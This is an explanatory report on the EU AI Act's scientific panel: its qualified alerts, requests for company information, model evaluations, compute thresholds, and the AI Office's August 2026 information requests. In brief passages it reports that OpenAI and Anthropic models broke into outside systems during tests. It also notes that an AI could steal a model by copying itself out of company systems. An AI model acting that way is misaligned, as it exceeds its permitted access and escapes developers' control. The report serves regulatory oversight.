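Article 7 of the Commission's regulation sets the most important limit on the Commission's control. Members may decide at any time to prepare a qualified alert, the panel's formal warning about a model, or to begin another of the panel's tasks. They do not need a request from the AI Office or the chair's approval. This matters most if the AI Office overlooks a danger or does not want to act on it, because a panel that could only answer questions would have no formal way to raise the issue.

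Panel members can begin work on their own initiative, but the Commission does not pay them for it, and a majority of the panel must approve an alert before it goes to the AI Office. Members also depend on the AI Office to obtain a company's internal documents.

Members can also seek evidence through thematic hearings, which might include companies, researchers or civil society organisations. Any three members can request one, but the regulation does not require the chair to pass their request to the secretariat. The call for applications described the secretariat's agreement as a requirement for hearings, but the regulation does not include this condition. The hearings do not have to be public, but the secretariat must publish who took part and what they concluded.

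The panel seems to have worked closely with the AI Office in its first months. According to the Commission's news article on the panel's meeting of 23 November 2026, the AI Office presented the priorities on which it needed scientific advice and invited members to propose other topics, which it would then discuss with them. This is a sensible way to plan work for 60 people, but the regulation does not require such a discussion before members start work. The Commission has not announced any hearing or any task that members began on their own initiative. The Commission's article is also the only detailed account of the meeting, so any disagreements between members and officials may not have become public.

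### What the public can see

Article 12 of the regulation requires the panel to work transparently. The secretariat must publish five things on a Commission website without undue delay:

- the members' names;
- their CVs and their declarations of interests, confidentiality and commitment;
- the rules of procedure;
- the panel's opinions and recommendations;
- the participants and conclusions of any hearings.

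The secretariat can withhold an opinion or recommendation if publishing it would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". The regulation does not define "strategic interests", which could cover a lot because governments connect AI with security and economic competition. The call for applications refers to the EU's general law on access to documents, which allows exceptions only to protect a specific public or private interest. The Commission's secretariat publishes the documents, so the Commission makes the first decision about what to withhold.

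The secretariat also does not have to publish minutes, voting results or the views of members who disagreed with an opinion. The list of what it must publish does not mention qualified alerts, so it is unclear whether the secretariat would have to publish one as a kind of opinion. ICCL had asked the Commission to publish the AI Office's decisions on the panel's requests for company information, and the reasons for them. Under the final regulation, the AI Office reports those decisions to the AI Board but has no duty to make them public.

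Confidentiality rules limit what members can say publicly. Each has signed a declaration of confidentiality and must follow the Commission's security rules for classified and other sensitive information. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also binds them to professional secrecy, even after they leave the panel. A member who thought the AI Office was ignoring a serious risk could criticise it in general terms, but could not reveal confidential evidence. The Commission can dismiss members who break these rules.

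The secretariat has met some of its publication duties. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, lists the 60 members and includes the declarations of confidentiality and commitment. It also links to a file of their biographies and declarations of interests. The page has no opinions, recommendations or hearing conclusions, which is unsurprising because in late November members were still discussing the scope of their first work on subjects such as cyber risk and loss of control.

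The rules of procedure are not on the page either, which is harder to explain because the panel had by then been in place for five months and had already held a special meeting. The panel may not have adopted the rules yet, or the secretariat may not have published them. Article 8 requires these rules to ensure that members follow the requirements on independence and confidentiality. Without them, people can read about a member's interests but cannot see what procedure the panel follows when those interests conflict with a task.

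## How can the panel warn the AI Office about a dangerous model?

The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, a reasoned warning that at least 31 of its 60 members have approved. The AI Office then normally has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers of investigation. It must consider the alert, but it does not have to investigate the model, place it in the systemic-risk category or restrict it. The Commission had not made any alert public by early December 2026.

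### The two grounds for an alert

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk.

To use the first ground, the panel has to identify a particular risk from a model and explain how it could affect the EU as a whole. Evidence that one model can break into software used by hospitals across Europe would probably be enough, but a general worry that AI models are getting better at hacking would not. This ground covers any general-purpose model, including those outside the systemic-risk category.

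The second ground is about classification. The panel needs reason to think that a model belongs in the stricter category because of its capabilities, training compute or reach, but it doesn't have to describe a specific harm. An obvious case is a model whose provider crossed the compute threshold and never notified the Commission. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* page, alerts supplement the AI Office's own monitoring, so that it learns of models that may belong in this category.

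The panel would do well to cite both grounds when the evidence supports both. Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model after any qualified alert, but Article 52, which sets out the procedure, mentions only alerts on the first ground. This looks like a drafting error, since Recital 113 describes alerts as a way to find models that need classifying. The discrepancy has little practical effect, because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

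Neither the Act nor the Implementing Regulation defines "reason to suspect". In ordinary terms, the panel needs facts that would make a reasonable expert suspicious. It does not have to prove that the model has harmed anyone or that the provider has broken the law. The Commission needs stronger grounds for some later steps, such as asking a provider to reduce a systemic risk, which it can do if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. A lower standard makes sense for an alert, because panel members may have only public evidence when they write one.

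Both grounds apply only to general-purpose models, so they may not cover some dangerous specialised ones. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines the concern that releasing ESM3, a model that generates proteins, could make biological weapons easier to develop. The paper concludes that the current rules do not seem to allow the Commission to classify ESM3 as a systemic-risk model. It attributes this to ambiguities in the Act and a narrower interpretation in the Commission's guidelines.

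The Act excludes such models less clearly than the guidelines do. Its criteria for designation, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* page, give biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs the Commission should consider. But the panel cannot send a qualified alert about a model that is not general-purpose, however dangerous it is.

### What an alert contains and who approves it

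An alert must give reasons and include at least three things:

- a point of contact at the provider;
- the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for the alert;
- any other information the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered on its own initiative.

The Act does not require a particular kind of evidence. Members could rely on published research, their own tests or the conclusions of a hearing.

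Under Article 18 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, a simple majority of the panel's members must approve an alert. The majority is of all members, not just those who vote, so abstaining or not replying has the same effect as voting against. If 29 members supported an alert, 5 opposed it and 26 did not reply, the alert would fail.

The panel can add more specific procedures in its rules of procedure. It is unclear whether those rules could let the panel approve an alert by silence procedure, because the regulation requires a majority decision and the rules are not public.

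The panel sends the alert and its evidence through a secure interface that the AI Office must provide. The interface must also allow alerts to be corrected, modified, withdrawn and closed. This is useful if later tests weaken the original evidence or if the provider fixes the problem.

### What the AI Office has to do with it

The AI Office's duties come from Article 90, Article 19 of the Implementing Regulation and the European Commission's *Article 92* page, which covers evaluations.

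| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the alert and decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or request corrective measures | Within two weeks of receiving the complete alert |
| Close the alert | If the AI Office decides to take none of these measures |
| Inform the AI Board | Before taking any of these measures |
| Consult the AI Board | Before evaluating a model |
| Appoint a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures, through the panel's secretariat and in consultation with the chair | Once the AI Office decides to take a measure |

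The two-week deadline improved on the 2024 draft, which ICCL had criticised for setting no time limit. But the AI Office can ask the responsible member for more information at any time before it decides. The alert then counts as incomplete until the information arrives, so the two weeks effectively start again. The regulation does not limit how many requests the AI Office can make, and it sets no consequence for missing the deadline.

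The deadline also covers only the measures in the first row of the table. Designating a model as a systemic risk is a separate decision under Article 52, which sets no time limit for it.

The AI Office doesn't have to tell the panel why it closed an alert, although it must give reasons if it refuses the panel's request for company information. This difference is hard to justify, because an alert needs more support within the panel than an information request. The regulation doesn't stop the panel from sending a second alert about the same model, but members will find it harder to write a better one if they don't know why the first failed.

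### What an alert can lead to

After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers under the Act to assess the matter. An explanatory passage on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* page uses stronger wording, referring to alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". A recital can help interpret an article, but it cannot make an optional step mandatory.

The Commission has three main ways to follow up an alert. It can demand documents or answers from the provider, have the model evaluated, or designate the model as posing a systemic risk. The first is the simplest, because most providers already have to keep technical documentation.

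The Commission may find it harder to start an evaluation if the model is not yet in the systemic-risk category. Article 92 mentions qualified alerts as a particular reason to investigate systemic risks, but only in models already in that category. For other models, it allows the Commission to evaluate whether the provider complies with the Act if the information gathered is insufficient. Article 90 lets the Commission use any of the powers in that part of the Act, so the Commission could argue that an alert is enough, but designating the model first would be safer.

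Designation has the most lasting effect, because it brings the stricter duties for systemic-risk models. It should also become public, because Article 52 requires the European Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

The provider can continue to sell the model while the AI Office considers an alert. An alert does not change the model's legal category or establish that the provider has broken the law.

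### An invented example

Suppose a company releases a model for programmers that it trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, or 60% of the compute threshold for systemic risk. About 4,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it, too few for the Act to presume a high market impact. The company has not notified the Commission.

An independent laboratory then tests the model on copies of 20 programs that European hospitals and electricity companies use. The model finds previously unknown security flaws in 12 of them and writes working attacks on 9, without human help. The most advanced models on the market achieve similar results.

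A panel member who specialises in cyber risk reads the laboratory's report and decides to prepare an alert on their own initiative. Two colleagues check the laboratory's method. Together they repeat part of the test through the model's public interface and get similar results.

Their draft cites both grounds, using the working attacks as evidence of a concrete risk and the comparison with leading models as evidence of high-impact capabilities. It also lists the member states where hospitals and electricity companies use the affected software, to show that the risk exists at EU level.

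In the panel's vote, 34 members support the alert, 6 oppose it and 20 do not reply. The alert passes with three more votes than it needs, and the member sends it on 1 March. On 10 March the AI Office asks for the full test records. The member provides them on 15 March, which completes the alert, and the AI Office has until 29 March to decide.

The Commission could close the alert, perhaps because the company has since added safeguards that block the attacks. It could demand the company's technical documentation and internal cyber test results. It could also designate the model based on its test results, its autonomy and the tools it can use, even though its compute and number of users weigh against designation. Annex XIII does not rank the criteria, so low compute would not prevent designation.

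The Commission would most likely start by requesting information, which would let it check the laboratory's findings before making a decision that the company could challenge in court. But the model would remain available in the meantime, and anyone with access could use it to look for the same flaws.

### Is a majority the right requirement?

The Commission's draft regulation required a qualified majority, which is more than a simple majority. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) called this "an unnecessarily high bar". The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, argued that an alert does not automatically lead to designation, and that requiring a qualified majority could cause deadlock while models were developing quickly. It asked for a simple majority, which the final regulation adopted.

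The regulation's preamble justifies the majority requirement by citing an alert's possible implications for the provider. An alert may lead to an investigation, and news of one could damage a company's reputation even if the AI Office closed it. Neither Article 90 nor the Implementing Regulation requires the panel to hear the provider before it votes. If the Commission later proposes a fine, the provider can ask to see the case file, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs such proceedings, excludes the panel's internal documents. The vote is therefore one of the provider's few protections against a weak alert.

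Requiring a majority also helps the panel, because the AI Office could dismiss a warning from three members more easily than one approved by 31 experts from different fields and countries. If any member could send an alert alone, the AI Office might receive many weak ones, each with its own two-week deadline.

The disadvantage of requiring a majority is that it delays alerts. Members have other jobs, and only some can judge a technical claim about cyberattacks or biological weapons. Specialists may have to persuade colleagues who know little about the subject, and every member who misses the vote makes a majority harder to reach. The Future of Life Institute's argument could support an even lower threshold. If an alert only prompts the AI Office to look at a model, it is not obvious why it should need 31 votes when 20 members, a third of the panel, can authorise a request for company information.

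But the Commission does not have to wait for a vote. It can request information or designate a model on its own initiative, and the regulation does not prevent a member from informing the AI Office of a danger while colleagues consider an alert. In an urgent case, the 2026 regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do this, the Commission needs both an initial finding that the provider has infringed the Act and a risk of serious damage. An infringement could be difficult to find in the invented example, because the stricter safety duties do not yet apply to the model. The Commission might have to argue that the company should have recognised the model's high-impact capabilities and notified it.

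The majority requirement is reasonable when the AI Office is willing to listen, because an informal warning can prompt it to start acting while the panel votes. The requirement is more of a problem when officials do not want to act and the members who see the danger cannot quickly get 31 votes. The regulation does not let the panel lower the requirement, but the panel could set a short voting deadline for urgent alerts in its rules of procedure.

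### Has the panel sent any alerts?

Article 90 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90* page, so by early December the panel had been able to send alerts for about four months. The European Commission's page on the panel describes alerting the AI Office to systemic risks as one of the panel's core responsibilities, but lists no alerts. The Commission's news article of 25 November on the panel's work doesn't report any either. The panel contributed to the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Commission can send information requests without an alert, so this isn't evidence that the panel sent one.

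No alert has been published, but the panel may still have sent one, since the secretariat has no clear duty to publish them. The AI Office could close an alert without the public ever finding out. The Future of Life Institute proposed publishing alerts without details that identify the model or provider, along with a summary of the AI Office's decision on each, but the final regulation includes neither proposal. Removing a company's name might not hide its identity, because only a few companies develop the most advanced models. The Commission could at least publish how many alerts it receives and how many it closes without action.

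## How can the panel obtain company information and help test models?

The panel cannot itself demand documents from an AI company. The member leading one of its tasks can ask the Commission to demand them if at least 20 of the 60 members agree and the AI Office finds the request necessary and proportionate. Members can test models for the Commission only if it appoints them to do so. By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any use of either power. Members had started planning their advisory work on subjects such as model evaluation, but the panel had not published any advice.

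### How the panel asks for documents

Under Article 91(3), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may send a provider a request for information after a "duly substantiated request" from the panel. The panel must need the information for its tasks. The provision cites the wrong paragraph of Article 68 for those tasks, but the European Commission's Implementing Regulation cites the right one. The regulation also sets out the procedure:

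1. The rapporteur leading the task writes the request. It names the rapporteur and contributors and states its purpose.
2. At least a third of the panel's members authorise the rapporteur to send it. With 60 members, a rapporteur and two contributors who all support the request need 17 more colleagues.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to assess the request, taking trade secrets into account. If it asks the rapporteur for more information, the two weeks start again once it has the answer.
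4. The Commission sends the provider a formal request with a deadline and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
5. The AI Office makes the answers available to the rapporteur through a secure system.

The rapporteur has to show that the task would be impossible without the information, and that the request goes no further than necessary in amount, scope, detail and type. A rapporteur advising on how much computation a company used to train a model could probably justify asking how many chips it used and for how long, but would find it much harder to justify asking for the whole training dataset.

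The first condition could cause problems because an expert can often give some advice based on public information, though with less confidence. The AI Office could then conclude that the expert was able to do the task without the missing documents. The regulation would work better if it also allowed requests for information that would make the advice substantially more reliable.

The AI Office must give the panel reasons if it refuses a request. But it does not have to act even when it considers a request justified, because the regulation provides only that it "may" then prepare a decision for the Commission. The Commission also has no deadline for sending the request to the provider.

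Only a rapporteur can request a company's documents, and the Commission appoints rapporteurs. A member could start investigating a model without permission and gather support from 20 colleagues, but would still need to be appointed before making a request.

### Who can see the answers

Only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally three people, can see what the company provides. Their access is temporary, although they can ask for an extension. The rapporteur must first sign a declaration promising to use the information only for the stated purpose, and describe how the group will keep it confidential. The AI Office can refuse access if it has grounds to expect a risk to data security or confidentiality, so the Commission could obtain a company's documents at the panel's request but not let the panel read them.

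These limits protect companies from leaks and may make them more willing to answer in detail, but they fit poorly with the rules on qualified alerts. If the rapporteur finds evidence in confidential documents of a serious danger, 31 members must approve an alert, and at least 28 of them will not have seen the evidence. The regulation does not specify how much the rapporteur may tell them.

The declaration could also make it harder to issue an alert. A rapporteur who obtained test results to help design a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) has promised to use them for that purpose, and read literally, that promise rules out using them in an alert. The rapporteur could make a second request naming the alert as its purpose. The AI Office would already have the documents and could act on them without waiting for the panel.

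It is unclear whether the panel used this procedure for its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's article about the questions does not mention a rapporteur or a vote. The access rules cover only information that the panel requested under Article 91(3), so they do not settle whether members may read the companies' answers.

Uuk's summary of the AI Board's 18 November meeting does not mention any requests from the panel either, though a short summary could easily leave them out.

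### When the Commission can test a model

Company documents describe what a provider found when it tested its own model. The AI Office can check those findings directly by evaluating the model. Article 92, as published on the European Commission's page, allows evaluations either to check compliance when the requested information is insufficient, or to investigate the risks of a model already in the systemic-risk category.

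The AI Office can investigate a systemic-risk model without any input from the panel. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* overstates the panel's role by describing an alert from the panel as the trigger for evaluations of systemic risk.

Before asking for access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. The dialogue could help officials decide what to test and could sometimes make an evaluation unnecessary.

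The Act lets the European Commission request access to a model through application programming interfaces (APIs), which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model, or through other technical means, including source code. The Commission's 2026 regulation on evaluations and fines mentions more specific kinds of access, which the table lists with examples of what a tester could do with each.

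| Type of access | Possible use in a test |
|---|---|
| API | Send the model thousands of tasks from outside the company |
| Internal access | Test a version that the public cannot use |
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Run a copy independently, or change it to see what it can do without its safeguards |
| Source code | Check how the company's software builds or runs the model |
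| Hosting infrastructure | Check how well the company protects the model from theft |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state | Observe or alter the model's internal calculations while it works |

The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported this in its comments on the draft, noting that the Act itself does not mention weights or hosting infrastructure. Broader access matters because tests through an API alone can underestimate a model's capabilities. If safeguards block most of the dangerous requests, a tester learns how well the safeguards work but not what the model could do if someone removed them.

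The Commission can also set minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the model must respond and how many requests it must handle. Without them, a provider could grant access but make it so slow that a large test would take months. Providers must not impose restrictions that seriously interfere with an evaluation, and the Commission can require them to stop logging its testers' activity, since a company could use the logs to see the test questions and train its model to do well on them.

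The Commission's request for access must suit the evaluation's objectives, so it should not demand a model's weights if an API is enough. The request must also give reasons and a deadline, and the provider can ask for more time. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, the regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began. By early December, the Commission had not announced any evaluations under Article 92, but it had started preparing for them. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation.

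### Panel members as testers

The AI Office can test a model itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission normally has to find outside experts through an open call or a procurement procedure, although it can keep a list of approved experts for later use. It can appoint panel members directly, which could save weeks or months if it needs to test a model urgently.

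Before letting a panel member evaluate a model, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, management, staff and resources. The general independence test for the panel covers only contracts during a member's term. Someone whose consulting contract with an AI company ended just before the June 2026 appointments could therefore join the panel, but the Commission would have to take the contract into account before letting that person test a model in the autumn.

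Experts also need adequate information security, whether they provide it themselves or use someone else's. This could be difficult for a professor who normally works on a university laptop, especially if the evaluation involves a model's weights. The simplest solution would be for the AI Office to provide secure computers.

The provider can object in writing to an expert. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not meet the criteria, if the expert's independence is in serious doubt, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

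Panel members may not take instructions when carrying out the panel's advisory tasks. Evaluating a model is not one of those tasks, and an expert does it on the Commission's behalf, so the Commission can presumably decide what to test and how.

A panel member's roles as adviser and evaluator can conflict. Suppose a member is drafting advice on whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk category, and the Commission appoints the same member to test that model. The member might be reluctant to report test results that contradict the draft. If the Commission sees a risk to the member's impartiality, a colleague takes over the advisory task and the member keeps the evaluation.

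This rule covers only tasks that the member is already working on. It does not address whether someone who has tested a model may later vote on an alert about it. An evaluator may know more about the model than anyone else on the panel, so a ban on voting could exclude the best-informed member. The rules of procedure could instead require the member to tell colleagues about the evaluation before the vote.

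### Advice on classification: measuring training compute

Most of the panel's work will probably be routine advice on testing methods and classification. Article 68(3), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists benchmarks among the testing methods and includes advice on classifying general-purpose AI systems as well as models. The panel also contributes to tools and templates, which could include a standard form for companies to report test results.

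Classification depends partly on how training compute is measured. Companies cannot always say exactly how many operations they used, so models close to the 10^25 threshold can be hard to classify.

A company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. If the model uses all its parameters for every token, a common estimate of its training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

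6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 operations

This is just below the threshold. The company can also start from its hardware. It used 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. Each chip can perform up to 10^15 operations per second, and the company estimates that the chips averaged 40% of that speed:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations

The second method puts the same model above the threshold. If the chips had averaged 37%, it would have given 9.6 × 10^24, the same as the first. A difference of three percentage points in one estimate can therefore determine whether the company has to notify the Commission.

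Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If this one used 20 billion of its 200 billion, the first estimate would fall to 9.6 × 10^23, less than a tenth of the threshold. Neither calculation includes fine-tuning or the generation of synthetic data, which also count towards the total.

The panel could advise the AI Office on which estimation method to accept for each type of model, which records to ask for, and what to do when one estimate is above the threshold and another is below it.

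The panel could build on earlier work. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, coordinated a pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025 that produced six reports on classifying general-purpose models. One of them, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), examined how to verify companies' figures. Its summary in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* mentions comparing different measurement methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. The last two could help find training runs that a company never declared. The report also proposes that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to the main training run, which would give the AI Office time to prepare before the model exists.

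*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another report in the series, covers how to decide which models are general-purpose. Two of its four authors, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo, now sit on the panel. Their experience should be useful, but if the AI Office asks the panel whether to adopt their framework, someone else should lead the task.

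The AI Office will need reliable methods soon. Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models were close to the threshold, which suggests that borderline cases will become more common. In November, Uuk summarised an open letter in which three civil society groups and their supporters asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute and test results.

### Advice on testing methods

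A test for dangerous abilities is harder to agree on than a way to count operations. For cyber risk, the AI Office needs to know whether a model can carry out a real attack, and a benchmark of short exercises may not show this. Test results can also depend on which tools the model has, how many attempts it gets and whether its safeguards are on. The panel could recommend standard test conditions so that the AI Office can compare results from different companies. In late November the panel's members were still discussing the scope of this work.

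The AI Office is also considering how outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites proposals for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations. An embedded evaluation gives independent evaluators employee-like access to a provider's unreleased models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office wants to know whether evaluators should see training data and incident records, how long they should stay, and when a company may delay or censor what they publish.

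The call is open to experts generally and does not mention the panel. Embedded evaluations also differ from Article 92 evaluations, in which the testers work for the Commission. But the panel could advise the AI Office on the same questions, since its tasks include evaluation methods.

That advice could create a conflict of interest that the panel's independence test does not cover. The call cites principles from Apollo Research, which panel member Marius Hobbhahn co-founded, as an example of a useful proposal. The European Commission's proposed scoring system for outside evaluators raises the same issue. Members who work for evaluators have practical knowledge, but their employers could gain or lose business depending on the rules. The declarations of interests should reveal these links, and the Commission could ask these members for evidence while leaving the drafting to others.

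### Help for national authorities

A national market surveillance authority investigating a recruitment tool built on a general-purpose model might ask for the panel's help, through the AI Office, to determine whether a fault comes from the tool or the model.

The panel can also support investigations that several countries run together. It can help the AI Office when countries disagree about a national restriction on an AI system and the Commission has to decide whether the restriction is justified. In all these cases, the panel only advises.

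The Commission has not reported any requests from national authorities. Demand may stay low until December 2027, when the first of the postponed rules for high-risk AI systems begin to apply and the authorities have more products to check. The 60 experts will then have to divide their time between national cases and the AI Office's work on the most advanced models.

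## What did the AI Office ask AI companies for in August 2026?

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent AI companies its first formal requests for information under the AI Act. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they keep those models safe and secure. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, including the duty to publish a summary of their training data. The Commission has not published the questions or named the recipients. It was assessing the answers in October, but by early December it had not announced any investigation or fine as a result. There is no evidence that the scientific panel helped write the questions.

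### What the AI Office wanted to know

The AI Office sent the requests, titled "Simple request for information", three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, wrote that they were not as simple as the title suggests. He has seen the AI Office's dealings with providers first-hand, but his firm sells compliance services and benefits if the requests look demanding. In his account, the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose and whether they pose systemic risk. It also expects them to have prepared their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

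Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. She named four subjects:

- how companies protect their models and the buildings and equipment that house them, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
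- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The first subject is the closest to the text of the Act, because Article 55 requires cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. An AI that steals a model could be copying itself out of the company's systems. The second and third subjects are less closely tied to the Act, since Article 55 requires companies to test their models but does not expressly require them to let outsiders do it or to follow outside advice.

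The Commission can still ask about both. Under Article 91, it can demand the documents providers already have to keep and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. A company could object that its handling of outside advice has nothing to do with compliance, but the Commission could reply that a company ignoring credible warnings is not properly reducing its risks.

Several news reports linked the requests to security incidents earlier in the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July that their models broke into outside systems during tests. The incidents probably made the safety questions more urgent. The most obvious issue they raised was how companies isolate a model during testing, which is not among the four subjects Virkkunen named. The questionnaires may still have covered it, since she was summarising them in an interview.

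The copyright questions had an older cause. Euractiv had previously found that many providers published little or no information about their training data. In March, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quoted an official who complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including through the mandatory training summary, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. So the Commission would have had reason to ask these questions even if the summer had passed without incident.

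A missing summary is not necessarily a breach yet if the model was on the market before August 2025, because the deadline for those models is August 2027.

### Which companies received the requests?

The Commission has confirmed some facts about the recipients without naming any of them. Virkkunen told Euractiv that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models. A Commission spokesman told the regulatory news service MLex that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026). In October, Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had also requested information from Chinese AI start-ups, according to *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, a Reuters report in Dunya News. The report does not specify whether the questions to Chinese companies concerned safety, copyright or both.

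Many Chinese developers release their models openly. The Commission can still ask them about copyright and training data, because the open-source exemptions do not cover those duties.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral are the obvious guesses for which companies received the safety questions. Euractiv asked all five whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. The Commission confirmed that it had recently been in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity but did not say whether either had received a formal request, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, an article that draws on the Italian news agency ANSA.

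Such guesses could be wrong. Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent the request to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them for months. A leading company might therefore have received no safety questions in August because it had already answered them informally. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. This does not establish that the two companies received the August request.

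### Why the press reports disagree

Most reports mention "more than 30" companies, but they differ on which questions the number refers to. One of these reports is *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an article by the news agency AFP, published in The Star, about what the Commission confirmed on 1 September.

| Report | Source of the information | What the "more than 30" companies were asked about |
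|---|---|---|
| Euractiv, 26 August | Interview with Virkkunen | Copyright |
| Borak, 26 August | Commission spokesman | Safety, security and training, taken together |
| The Star (AFP), 2 September | Commission and its spokesman | Mostly safety and copyright |
| Dunya News (Reuters), 10 October | Background to an interview with Virkkunen | Safety and security, with questions on transparency and copyright later |

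Most likely, more than 30 companies received some kind of request, most or all of them received copyright questions, and a smaller group received safety questions. This fits the spokesman's total, Virkkunen's statement that only some developers had to answer on safety, and Mätzler's account that providers of systemic-risk models received questions on top of the general ones. Article 55 applies only to those providers, so the AI Office had little reason to send everyone the full set of safety questions.

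Reuters probably applied the total to the safety questions alone. It gives the figure as background and does not attribute it to Virkkunen. Reuters' order of events is also doubtful, because Euractiv had already described the copyright requests on 26 August. The Commission may have sent more copyright questions in September, but it has not announced a second round.

The Act limits fines for providers of general-purpose models to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, which reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026. The Commission's explanation of its enforcement powers also gives 3%. Reuters reported a maximum of 7%, probably from the Act's top tier of penalties, which applies only to prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. AI CERTs gives that tier as 7% or €35 million and lists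 it separately from the limit for general-purpose models.

A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million under the correct limit, compared with €1.4 billion under the one Reuters gave. For a provider with a turnover below €500 million, the limit is the fixed amount of €15 million, because 3% of its turnover would be less than that.

Lawfare made the opposite mistake by giving a lower maximum fine, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that fail to comply with an information request or refuse access to a model. Article 101 sets the same maximum for them as for companies that break the Act's main rules. Lawfare calculated that this maximum would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet.

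### From a request to a fine

An information request is an early step in enforcement, and most cases may never go much further. The Commission's main options, from the mildest to the most severe, are:

1. **Dialogue.** The AI Office discusses compliance with the provider informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these talks a "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where they are not enough.
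2. **A simple request.** The Commission formally asks for documents or answers by a deadline.
3. **A binding decision.** If the company does not answer, the Commission can send a second, stricter demand.
4. **An evaluation.** The AI Office or its appointed experts test the model.
5. **Required measures.** The Commission can tell the provider to comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.
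6. **A fine.** The Commission can fine the provider for breaking the Act or for failing to cooperate with any of the formal steps.

The Commission can skip some steps. For example, it can fine a company for a false answer without testing its model, and in urgent cases it can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings.

The distinction between a simple request and a binding decision comes from other EU laws, including competition law. Under those laws, a company normally can't be fined for declining to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for giving a misleading answer. Once the Commission adopts a binding decision, the company can also be fined for not answering. Euractiv described a similar process for the August requests, in which companies that do not answer receive a second request and risk a fine only after that.

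The AI Act does not make this distinction. Article 91 provides for one kind of request and requires the provider to answer it, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. Read literally, these articles let the Commission fine a company for ignoring the first request. If the Commission tried this, the company could argue in court that the word "simple" had led it to expect a second chance. The Commission can avoid the dispute by sending a second request, which would take more time but make a later fine easier to defend.

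#### False and missing answers

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This is a separate ground for a fine, so a company with excellent security could still be fined for describing it inaccurately. A company that took reasonable care cannot be fined on this ground for an honest mistake.

A company's lawyers may send the answers, but the company remains fully responsible for them, including any errors.

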